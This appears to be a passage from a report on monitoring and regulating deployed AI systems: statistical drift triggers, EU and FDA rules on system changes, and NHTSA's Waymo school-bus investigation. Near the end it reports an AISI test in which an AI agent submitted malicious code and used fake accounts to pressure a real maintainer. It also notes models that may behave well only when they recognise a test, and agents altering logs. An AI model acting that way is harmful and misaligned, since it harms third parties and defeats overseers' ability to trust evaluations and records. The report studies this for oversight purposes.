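In exchange, the hospital loses the lifetime guarantee. Because a CUSUM starts over each time it returns to zero, chance alone will eventually make it flag a sound tool. In this example, that happens about once every 15,000 to 20,000 cases, or every three to four years. That rate is tolerable if a flag leads to a few hours of review, but not if it shuts the tool down automatically.

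Li compared an e-process with the Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM. Once tuned on 60 unchanged streams, Page–Hinkley controlled false alarms, but it detected a subtle change in the AI judge in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other. The e-process detected it in 97% and 83%. However, the change came after 300 of 1,200 items, which favours a method that does not restart, so the result provides little evidence about a tool that fails after working well for several years.

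### When the guarantee does not apply

The bet is fair only if each case has at most a 2% chance of being a miss, given everything that came before. Misses often come in clusters. If a faulty blood pressure monitor causes five misses in one afternoon, they add 3.47 to the total, three quarters of the amount needed for a flag, even though they share one cause, which the hospital may already have fixed.

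In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested a monitor on software that continually corrected AI forecasts of quantities such as traffic and the weather. The monitor's guaranteed limit on false alarms assumes that the order of the data carries no information. On artificial data that met this assumption, the monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On real data that nobody had tampered with, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, although the guarantee would have allowed about seven.

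Some of those alarms may have reflected real changes. But Han and Qu also ran the full system on artificial data with no drift, and it raised an alarm in all 60 runs. The software kept adapting, so the monitored errors depended on one another.

Each alarm automatically made the software adapt more aggressively and partly reset itself. During one disturbance in the weather data, this response raised the error to about 12 times what it was without the monitor. A hospital should therefore be reluctant to let a statistical alarm retrain or reconfigure a tool without a review.

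Dolin and colleagues warn that hospital data often break the assumption behind such monitors that cases are independent, though their own tests still assume this within each period. Han and Qu recommend running the actual monitor on data without drift before trusting its stated false-alarm rate. The hospital could similarly run its trigger on records from a period when doctors had confirmed that the tool worked well.

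### Missing and late answers

All these tests require data on which patients the tool missed. If half of the missed patients go home and never return, a true miss rate of 4% will appear to be about 2%, and the trigger will not fire. The hospital can correct for this by following up a random sample of patients from the non-urgent queue, for instance by telephone.

Late answers create a different bias if the hospital learns of errors sooner than it confirms correct results. Families may report a missed stroke within days, while doctors need a month to confirm that other patients were fine. Recent data would then contain too many misses. The hospital can avoid false alarms by waiting the same 30 days before it enters any case, but this delays every detection by 30 days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) proposes monitoring substitute measures in the meantime, although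 its evaluation still relies on simple thresholds.

A second AI model can help a hospital get a more precise estimate from a small number of expert reviews. For example, the model might read 15,000 records from the non-urgent queue and judge that 0.6% of those patients needed urgent care. Doctors separately check 1,000 of the records and find seven such patients, while the model finds four in the same sample. The model's rate in that sample is 0.3 percentage points too low, so the hospital raises its overall estimate from 0.6% to 0.9%. An inaccurate model doesn't bias the corrected estimate, because the doctors' sample measures the model's error.

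Zhang, Cai and colleagues built a monitor on this principle in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). At each step, the monitor received one case with a true answer and 15 without. The researchers gradually added noise to the images an image classifier had to label, and separately gave a language model harder questions.

| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of data | Alarm with true answers only |
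|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Answering questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The second model shortened the delay by about a fifth in the first task and an eighth in the second. A monitor that used no true answers raised no alarm in the image test. Better labelling models shortened the delay more. On the question task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five models and at step 450 with the strongest. These tests generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is too high for a trigger that restricts a system. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

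### Changes that do no harm

A monitor that tracks only inputs can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose a hospital group sees 500,000 patients in each of two years, and their average age rises from 50.0 to 50.1. With a typical spread of ages, this difference would be statistically significant on a standard test, but it is very unlikely to affect how well the group's AI tool works.

Dolin and colleagues separate tests for changes in the data from tests for worse performance. A performance test can check whether results have fallen by more than a tolerance the hospital chose in advance, or below a fixed minimum. A change in inputs is a good reason to review more cases, but only the performance test shows whether the change did harm.

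*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to detect harmful changes without knowing the correct answers for new cases. The method trains a second model to predict where the first makes large errors, and raises an alarm when the share of predicted large errors grows. The second model only has to rank cases roughly by error size. In tests on data such as house prices and bicycle rentals, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but still identified between 40% and 90% of the cases with large errors.

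The false-alarm guarantee holds only if harmless cases that look risky do not become more common. The method can also miss harmful changes. In the earlier example of an infection that makes a mild cough dangerous, the second model cannot detect that the correct answers have changed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites theorems that limit what anyone can infer about performance without those answers. Experts therefore still need to review a sample of cases, and monitoring without labels can supplement their reviews.

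Sometimes an outcome becomes more common although the model still ranks cases as well as before. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) studies models that predict which American homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more do, and the predicted probabilities become too low. Xu takes the number of early repayments each month as given and examines only which loans were repaid early. If the model's scores still distinguish those loans from the rest as well as before, the bank can keep the model and adjust the overall level of its probabilities.

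Xu tested this on a sample of 1.3 million loans. In data from January 2016 to August 2025, the test for a changed level crossed its threshold in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged. A test for a serious weakening of the link between scores and repayments, with a lifetime false-alarm limit of 5%, raised no alarm for either model. A more sensitive test for any change in that link detected a weakening in the unchanged model in April 2018.

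Xu also examined a common dashboard measure, the chance that a model scores a loan that is repaid early higher than one that is not. For the retrained model, simulations with a constant link reproduced 70% of the month-to-month variation in this measure, though with a wide margin of error. Most of the movement on such a dashboard may therefore be unrelated to any deterioration in the model.

### Subgroups

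An average can hide a serious decline in a small group. Suppose one urgent patient in ten is over 80, and the tool's miss rate for these patients rises from 2% to 8% while it stays at 2% for everyone else. The overall rate is then 2.6%. The statistic in the test of 2% against 4% rises on average only when the overall rate is above 2.9%, so the hospital will probably never see a flag.

A separate test for patients over 80 would flag the tool after about 126 of their cases. The hospital reviews about ten of these patients a week, so this takes 13 weeks. If it tests ten groups separately, keeping the total false-alarm chance at 1% requires raising the threshold for each group from 100 to 1,000, which lengthens the wait to 19 weeks. A hospital can shorten the wait by reviewing more records from the groups it considers most at risk.

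Li found the same effect in experiments. When quality fell on only one topic, a pooled test never detected the change at any of three sampling rates, while separate tests for each topic did.

Differences between groups can be large. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a deployed hospital model that predicts respiratory failure. The model scored 0.97 at ranking patients under 50 by risk and 0.82 at ranking those aged 65 or older, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The project also used a CUSUM to track the gap between men and women over 18-day periods.

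A system's performance may decline for a group the hospital did not think to list. Dolin and colleagues suggest searching for the group with the largest decline among those above a minimum size, but they consider how to do this reliably an open problem. The more groups a hospital searches, the more likely it is to find one that looks worse by chance.

### When people act on the output

A useful prediction can look wrong because someone acted on it. If a tool warns that a patient is likely to develop a severe infection, and a doctor gives antibiotics in time, the patient stays well. The record shows a warning without an infection. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) calls this outcome bias. Leaving treated patients out of the evaluation causes selection bias instead, because doctors treat the patients who seem most at risk.

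*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows when a hospital can still learn from untreated patients. The hospital must compare patients with the same predicted risk. Also, either the decision to treat must depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or any remaining difference between treated and untreated patients must stay constant over time.

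One test of a CUSUM chart based on this method used records of 2,434 surgical patients and a model that predicted nausea after an operation. Monitoring began in December 2019, with the false-alarm chance set at 20%. The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had begun in May, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Detection therefore took about half a year, even with a generous allowance for false alarms.

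When doctors trust a tool too much, a monitor can take longer to detect that the tool's errors are growing. In simulations where doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, few high-risk patients remained untreated, and the monitor took much longer to detect errors that grew mainly in the high-risk group. Trust made little difference when errors grew equally among low-risk patients.

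A control group provides better evidence. For a system that selects employees for promotion, AESIA recommends forming one by continuing to evaluate some staff by hand. A hospital could randomly withhold the tool's advice for some patients, but only if doctors consider this ethical. Withholding advice about emergencies would be much harder to defend than withholding a prediction of nausea.

### When the grader changes

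An AI judge that becomes stricter can also cause false alarms. Li builds a continuous test from the safeguard described earlier, a fixed set of examples that people have already graded. The judge regrades these examples one at a time, mixed in with its normal work.

Two e-processes run side by side, one on the product's grades and one on the fixed examples. If the process on the fixed examples raises an alarm before the other, or within 300 items after it, the method attributes the alarm to a change in the judge. Li tested this by giving the judge stricter instructions, and the method correctly identified a changed judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and all 120 on summaries. In half of these runs the product had also become worse, but the method still reported only the change in the judge. A team therefore has to retest the product after repairing the judge.

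The fixed set has to be large enough and the judge has to regrade it often enough. In another test, Li used 50 examples instead of 200 and had the judge regrade one after every 20 items instead of every five. The method then attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

Teams may also use the judge's grades to choose a new prompt or train a model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that this can favour errors the judge misses, so the grades may improve while care does not. It calls for an independent clinical test of each change based on a judge's grades.

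### Reports without a denominator

Medicines regulators face a harder problem because they receive reports of suspected side effects but often do not know how many people took the drug, so they cannot calculate anything like a miss rate. Instead, they look for disproportionality, where one side effect makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports.

Suppose a regulator has 200 reports about a new drug, and 20 of them mention liver damage. It also has 100,000 reports about other drugs, and 2,000 of those mention liver damage. The proportional reporting ratio is:

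(20/200) / (2,000/100,000) = 10% / 2% = 5

One widely used rule flags a drug and a side effect if this ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how surprising the difference would be by chance, is at least 4. The ratio of 5 means only that liver damage is five times as common among this drug's reports as among the others, not that the drug makes liver damage five times as likely.

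Publicity can distort the result. If a news story about rashes prompts 800 more reports about the new drug, the share of reports that mention liver damage falls from 20 of 200 to 20 of 1,000, and the ratio drops to 1. The signal disappears even though the drug is as dangerous as before. Regulators also test thousands of combinations of drugs and side effects, so chance alone produces many flags.

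An AI authority could use the same method on incident reports. Suppose missed strokes make up 12 of 40 reports about one triage tool, but only 40 of 400 reports about its competitors. The ratio of these shares is 3, which would justify a closer look at how the tool handles strokes. But if the tool missed every kind of emergency three times as often as its competitors, each kind would make up a normal share of its reports, and the ratio would be 1. The method can find an unusual weakness but not a tool that is bad at everything. To find such a tool, the authority needs to know how many patients each tool has sorted.

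The comparison also depends on companies using the same categories. If one company files missed strokes under "wrong queue" and another files them under "delayed treatment", the authority may flag a difference that comes only from how the companies classify incidents.

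## Changes to the system as triggers

A statistical trigger detects a decline after it has begun. When a company deliberately changes its system, the change can trigger a review before anyone is harmed.

### Why old evidence may not apply to a new version

Suppose the company retrains the triage tool, and the old and new versions each miss 200 of a hospital's 10,000 urgent patients a year. The old version mostly missed patients with vague stomach pain. Nurses learned to watch for them and caught half of the tool's mistakes. The new version mostly misses patients with strokes, which the nurses don't expect, so they catch only a quarter. The number of urgent patients missed by both the tool and the nurses rises from 100 to 150 a year, although the tool's miss rate is still 2%.

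Frequent updates also leave little time to collect evidence. If the company updates the tool every four weeks, doctors who check 100 urgent cases a week will check only 400 for each version. The sequential test needs about 580 to detect a doubling of the miss rate. The hospital can continue the count across versions, but it must then record which version and threshold were used for each patient, or it won't know which update to investigate.

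### When a changed system counts as new in the EU

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". According to the European Commission's page, this is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or modifies its intended purpose.

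The Act's preamble is stricter than the definition. The European Commission's *Recital 128* calls for a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Under the definition, the company first has to find out whether the change affected compliance, which may take much of the testing needed for a new assessment. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not override its articles.

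The European Commission's *Article 43* adds an exemption for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A company that retrains its tool by hand can't use this exemption, but it can rely on the definition of a substantial change, which excludes any change the company planned.

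Both routes depend on what the original documentation says. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank analysis that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. However, the Act's annex on documentation makes it harder for a company to cover almost any change by writing that it will "retrain the tool as needed". As Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the annex requires a detailed description of the planned changes, the technical means of keeping the system compliant, and signed test reports.

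For most uses listed in Annex III, however, including emergency triage, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It therefore writes the plan, judges whether the plan is good enough, and later decides whether a change falls within it. An authority can disagree only if it learns of the change. The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, and none seem to have appeared since.

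### Is it still the same system?

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats these rules as an answer to the old philosophical question of whether a thing remains the same when its parts change. One of the paper's examples is a triage tool much like the one in this report. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the tool every night for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy remains stable and the provider insists that the tool is the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

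Ferrario's test is whether the system still has the same function, must meet the same requirements, and meets them to the same degree. The new fairness constraints and explanations change the requirements, so the tool is a new system unless the provider planned for these changes. Clinicians could therefore be right to object even though accuracy had not changed.

The third condition is harder to apply, because almost every update changes performance slightly. Ferrario suggests combining the measures into a few broad levels and considering reassessment only when the system crosses from one level to another. But if the top level covered tools that find 95% to 100% of urgent patients, a fall from 99% to 95% would multiply the missed cases by five without leaving that level, while a fall from 95.1% to 94.9% would prompt a reassessment. Combining measures also lets a good result hide a bad one,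 as in Alsayed's deployment score.

Ferrario also finds that the Act has no test for whether two copies in use at the same time are the same system. If the company retrains the triage tool separately for each of 50 hospitals, a missed stroke at one hospital may come from a fault in that version alone or from one that all 50 share. An authority has to decide which versions to recall, and the company may have an interest in calling them different systems.

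### The American plan for future changes

In December 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, describes how this works:

1. The maker describes each planned change and the reason for it. It also explains whether the software will make the change automatically, and whether the change will apply everywhere or only at certain sites. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.
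2. The maker writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update. The protocol sets the pass marks in advance and explains how the maker will inform users.
3. The maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change against the device without any changes. It also considers how the changes might interact and what they would do together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device, and can refuse it or ask for a narrower one.
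5. After authorisation, the maker follows the protocol for each change and documents the results. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. If it fails, the maker cannot release it under the plan.

A change falls outside the plan if the plan does not describe it or the maker departs from the protocol. The FDA's ordinary rules then apply. For most devices, these require a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. A maker will generally also need a new application to alter the plan itself.

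The American and European rules both let companies make some changes without a new review if they planned those changes in advance. The main difference is that the FDA examines the plan before the company can use it, while many European providers will assess their own plans.

### The triage tool under both sets of rules

The triage tool estimates the probability that a patient needs urgent care, and puts the patient in the urgent queue if the estimate reaches an alert threshold. Suppose a new hospital buys the tool, and the company retrains it on the hospital's records and lowers the threshold from 10% to 6%. The hospital sees 50,000 patients a year, of whom 10,000 need urgent care.

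| Patients per year | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients whom the tool misses | 200 | 100 |
| Non-urgent patients in the urgent queue | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Total in the urgent queue | 15,800 | 19,900 |
| Share of the urgent queue that needs urgent care | 62% | 50% |

The miss rate has halved, but the urgent queue has grown by about a quarter. Unless the hospital adds staff, patients who need urgent care will wait longer. The change would pass a test that counted only missed patients, even though it might do more harm than good.

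Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which apply to triage from December 2027, neither change is a substantial modification if the original assessment covered both. Otherwise, the company has to work out whether they affect compliance. Retraining probably does if it makes the tool noticeably less accurate for some patients. It is less clear whether changing the threshold does. CERRE discusses a retailer that uses the vendor's settings to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. This may change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same, but CERRE leaves open whether it is a substantial modification. Because its queue is a quarter longer, the triage company would be wise to treat its own threshold change as one.

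The intended purpose matters too, because it includes the context and conditions of use in the provider's documentation. If the company assessed the tool for adults and the new hospital treats children, the purpose has changed, however accurate the tool is. According to CERRE, the EU's general guide to product rules lets a company doing a new assessment skip tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

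In the United States, suppose the FDA has authorised a plan that allows retraining for new hospitals and any threshold from 5% to 12%. The plan sets two pass marks:

- The tool misses no more than 12 of 1,000 urgent patients from the new hospital whose records the company kept out of the retraining.
- The urgent queue grows by no more than 10%.

The first test allows at most 12 missed urgent patients rather than 20 (2%), because a bad version might do well by luck. A version that really misses 2% of urgent patients has about a 4% chance of passing, and one that misses 1% has about a 79% chance. The new version would therefore probably pass the first test, but it would fail the second. The company could try a threshold of 8%, or ask the FDA to authorise the version with the longer queue.

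If the triage tool is legally a medical device, the European procedure may be closer to the American one. Under the July 2026 amendments, a system covered by both Annex III and certain EU product laws follows the product law's procedure. For medical devices, this often involves an outside assessor.

### Changes that other people make

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a hospital or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If the hospital's engineers lower the threshold below the range the company assessed, the hospital could be responsible for a new conformity assessment. The original company must then supply information and technical access.

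However, CERRE finds no direct duty on the hospital to tell the company about the change. The company might keep combining this hospital's results with those from 49 others and mistake the effect of the new threshold for a fault in its software. A contract can instead require hospitals to report changes to settings.

A new use can also turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. If a hospital sets up a general chatbot to sort emergency patients, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though nobody has altered the chatbot. It is less clear whether the same applies if nurses only ask the chatbot to summarise patients' notes and then sort the patients themselves. CERRE raises the same doubt about recruiters who use a chatbot to summarise CVs. It adds that a chatbot able to plan and use other software might carry out a high-risk task without anyone deciding that it should.

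*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes a related weakness in the first draft of the Act, whose ban on manipulative systems depended on what a system was intended to do. Few vendors would admit to a forbidden intention, and they could sell general-purpose systems that customers then reconfigured. Article 25 makes the customer responsible for a new high-risk use, but the customer may know much less about the system than the vendor.

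Many products also depend on a model from another company. Suppose the triage tool uses a language model to read the nurses' notes, and the supplier replaces that model with a newer one. The supplier will have tested the new model, but probably not on triage. The change could alter the tool's response to any note, so it is harder to describe in advance than a new threshold. The tool's maker should keep using the old model until the new one has passed the triage tests, which is possible only if the supplier keeps the old version available that long.

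The EU has a separate test for changes to general-purpose models themselves. A company that modifies one can become the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, a threshold that Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses. Computing power is easy to measure, but a modification that uses little of it can change a model's behaviour more than one that uses a lot. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has therefore studied ways to measure the change in behaviour, for instance by comparing the original model's answers with the modified model's. Neither approach settles whether a triage tool built on the model has changed substantially.

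Updating one AI system can even make another work less well, though the other has not changed. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients for deterioration afterwards. The second system gives earlier warnings for patients the first has rated high-risk. The first system's provider then retrains it under a plan made in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the second system's provider tested it with the old ratings. If the new ratings put more patients in the low-risk group, the second system may warn about them too late. A hospital should therefore recheck every system that uses another system's output when that other system is updated.

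### Whether small changes can escape review

An advance plan may let a company transform its system through small steps, none of which requires a review. Suppose the triage company's plan lets each version's miss rate be up to 0.2 percentage points higher than the last version's. After ten updates, the company could raise the rate from 2% to 4% without breaking the rule. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius made a similar point about the draft ban on manipulation, under which harm could build up without any single event being serious enough to count.

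The plan can prevent this by comparing every version with the one the regulator originally reviewed. The total increase could then never exceed 0.2 points, however many updates there were. In its guidance, the FDA similarly asks makers to compare each change with the unchanged device and to assess all the changes together. US law also keeps the baseline fixed when a competitor seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to the triage tool. The competitor must compare its device with the version the FDA cleared, without later changes made under the plan.

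A fixed comparison works only if the tests can detect the difference. Reliably detecting a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 2.2% would take tens of thousands of urgent cases, so a company with 1,000 test cases needs a stricter pass mark, like the limit of 12 misses. It also has to count its failed attempts, because if it tests 20 versions that all miss 2% of patients, each on a fresh sample, there is about a 56% chance that at least one will pass by luck.

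CERRE suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it warns about the extra cost. The AI Act already has something similar for systems that need a certificate from an outside assessor, because these certificates expire after at most four or five years. Providers that assess their own systems have no such deadline. Ferrario doubts that a provider can anticipate every permissible change, which is another reason to review the whole system periodically.

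If every update needs a full review that takes six months, a company that finds a fault in January may leave it in place until July, or save up its repairs for one large update whose effects are harder to separate. Advance plans are therefore worth having for changes whose effects a company can measure against a fixed standard. Periodic review is still necessary for effects the plan's tests do not cover, such as nurses who stop checking the tool because each new version seems slightly better.

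## From flag to restriction

Road safety regulators have long had a procedure for deciding what to do about a car flagged for a possible defect. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now applies its procedure to driverless taxis.

### How NHTSA handles a suspected defect

Very few signals lead to a formal investigation. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) reports that the agency received 75,267 consumer complaints in 2019, of which 32,482 needed a closer look. The agency conducted only 88 formal investigations, partly because manufacturers often agreed to a recall after discussing the evidence.

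No fixed number of complaints opens an investigation, as NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* explains. Staff instead rank each suspected defect by how often it occurs, how badly it could injure someone, and whether the driver would have any warning. In the agency's generic matrix, red marks the highest priority and green the lowest:

| Possible injury | Warning | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 4 | Frequency 5 |
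|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or fatal | Poor or none | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Poor or none | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Severe or fatal | Reasonable or good | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Reasonable or good | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Minor | Not considered | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

A moderate injury that comes without warning ranks above a fatal one that comes with good warning. The hospital's triage tool would belong in the top row, because a stroke patient placed in the wrong queue gets no sign of the mistake.

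A formal investigation can go through four steps:

1. In a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA asks the manufacturer for data and considers whether the evidence points to an unreasonable safety risk.
2. If it needs more evidence, it begins an engineering analysis, which can include vehicle tests and questions to other manufacturers.
3. If it has enough evidence of a safety defect and the manufacturer still hasn't acted, a panel of experts may review the case before NHTSA requests a recall.
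4. NHTSA can formally decide that a defect exists and order a recall. The Justice Department can also ask a court to compel one.

Most cases end before the last step because the manufacturer files a recall itself. The law requires it to file within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about a safety defect. If NHTSA later doubts that the repair worked, it can open a recall query.

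### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Like other cars, they must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation after a single media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

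Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's account of the following weeks. The table combines that account with the later official steps.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases new driving software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first known case of the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation of about 2,000 vehicles |
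| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to issue an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles |
| 3 December | NHTSA sends Waymo a detailed request for information |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 driving systems |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

The recall query is the latest stage. NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. The agency aims to finish such queries within eight months, which would be by July 2027.

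### Checking that the signal is real

NHTSA had good reason to take the video seriously, even though one video is weak evidence about a fleet. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and a mistake that a bystander happens to film in a fleet that large is probably not the only one. The agency concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before.

The next problem was that the counts differed. Waymo's recall report mentions 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded another six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing lists eight citations from Austin and that the total number of incidents is confidential.

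These figures can all be correct, because not every violation leads to a citation, and Waymo counted only citations it had linked to one fault.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) set a common definition that covered any case in which a Waymo car passed a school bus while its stop arm was out, or while the bus was preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so, or finishing. NHTSA also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, 25 violations could mean a failure rate of 5% (25 of 500 encounters) or 0.05% (25 of 50,000).

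The finding that most incidents came after the fix shows that the cars kept passing school buses, but the fix may still have made this less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while the later period was much longer. If there had been 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 20 in the following 30 weeks, two thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate had fallen from 1.1 to 0.7.

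### Finding the cause

According to Waymo, its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses, and the fault appeared when the August release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road. The fix gave waiting for the bus priority over clearing the road.

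The fix did not end the violations, which suggests that this was not the only cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars. The car stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

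The board has not yet determined the probable cause. But this failure looks different from the one in the recall report, because the car had stopped correctly and moved on only after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Preventing a repeat might require a clearer camera view for the worker, a second opinion, or a rule that the car waits until the stop arms retract.

How reviewers define a problem affects when they consider it solved. Waymo may well have fixed the August release's software fault in November 2025, but if reviewers define the problem as driverless cars passing school buses, the January incident belongs to the same case. NHTSA chose the broader definition and will use its recall query to investigate both what caused the later incidents and whether the fix was adequate.

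A definition can also be too broad. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened a separate evaluation. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, so investigators have to ask whether the car was driving cautiously enough for a street full of children. Adding this collision to the school bus count would not have helped them answer that question or the one about school buses.

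NHTSA asked Waymo for evidence that could separate such causes. For each possible violation, it requested video from at least 30 seconds before until 30 seconds after, including video of any remote assistance, and a reconstruction showing the car's planned path and its predicted paths for other road users. A company that fails to answer fully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

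### Replaying a failure

A reconstruction shows what a system did. Investigators can find out what it would have done in slightly different circumstances by replaying the failure, which means running the same version of the system on the same inputs and changing one thing at a time.

Suppose investigators rerun the triage tool on the record of the woman who had a stroke but reported only dizziness. Changing her age or blood pressure leaves her in the non-urgent queue, but changing the nurse's note to "dizzy and unsteady" moves her to the urgent queue. The investigators then know that the tool depends too heavily on the nurse's wording, and they can look for other patients whose notes mention dizziness but not unsteadiness.

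Investigators can replay a case only if the hospital has kept the record and the company has kept the old version of the system. If the system's answers vary, they also need many runs. If an AI agent misbehaves in 30 of 100 replays, and in 28 of 100 after investigators change its instructions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used replay to investigate an incident in its July 2026 test of how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

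AISI's early explanations were about mistakes in its own test. Cyber Daily reported that the institute had set up some tasks incorrectly, so that they had no apparent solution, and this pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers had also wrongly assumed that they did not need to tell the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access).

The model might also have mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When AISI asked it separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful.

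These results make it unlikely that the model attacked because it thought the target was fictional or did not recognise the harm. If telling the model that the victim is real doesn't reduce the attacks, a supervisor shouldn't rely on such a notice as an interim measure, and should instead cut off the model's access to the open internet during similar tests. The replay leaves open whether an explicit ban on social engineering would have worked, because telling the model that someone is real doesn't instruct it to leave that person alone.

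In the same replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or better at recognising a test and behaving well in it. A replay cannot easily show which, because investigators usually have to replace real people and websites with copies, which may reveal the test. Evidence from real use, such as activity logs, is therefore still necessary, but agents can alter logs they can reach, as some did in the Hugging Face incident.

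### Judging severity and reach

Waymo reported that the defect in its cars had caused no collisions. But passing a stopped school bus could kill a child, who would have little warning. In NHTSA's generic matrix, such a defect is yellow at the lowest frequency and red at all others. Waymo said the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing. If so, that lowers the chance that a violation ends in a collision, but not the collision's severity.

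It is easier to estimate how many vehicles a software fault affects than to do so for many mechanical faults. A weak bolt may fail in only a few cars from a batch, but Waymo estimated that all 3,067 systems had the defect because they ran the same software. The repair was also fast because the software was shared and Waymo owns the vehicles. It updated them all in less than two weeks, whereas owners of ordinary cars may ignore a recall notice for years.

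Reviewers must also decide what to compare the system with. Before Waymo decided on a recall, its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. The comparison with human drivers matters if a regulator is considering taking the robotaxis off the road, because many passengers would then ride with human drivers. It is a poor reason to leave a known fault in place, because repairing the fault does not move passengers to human drivers.

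### How much evidence each measure needs

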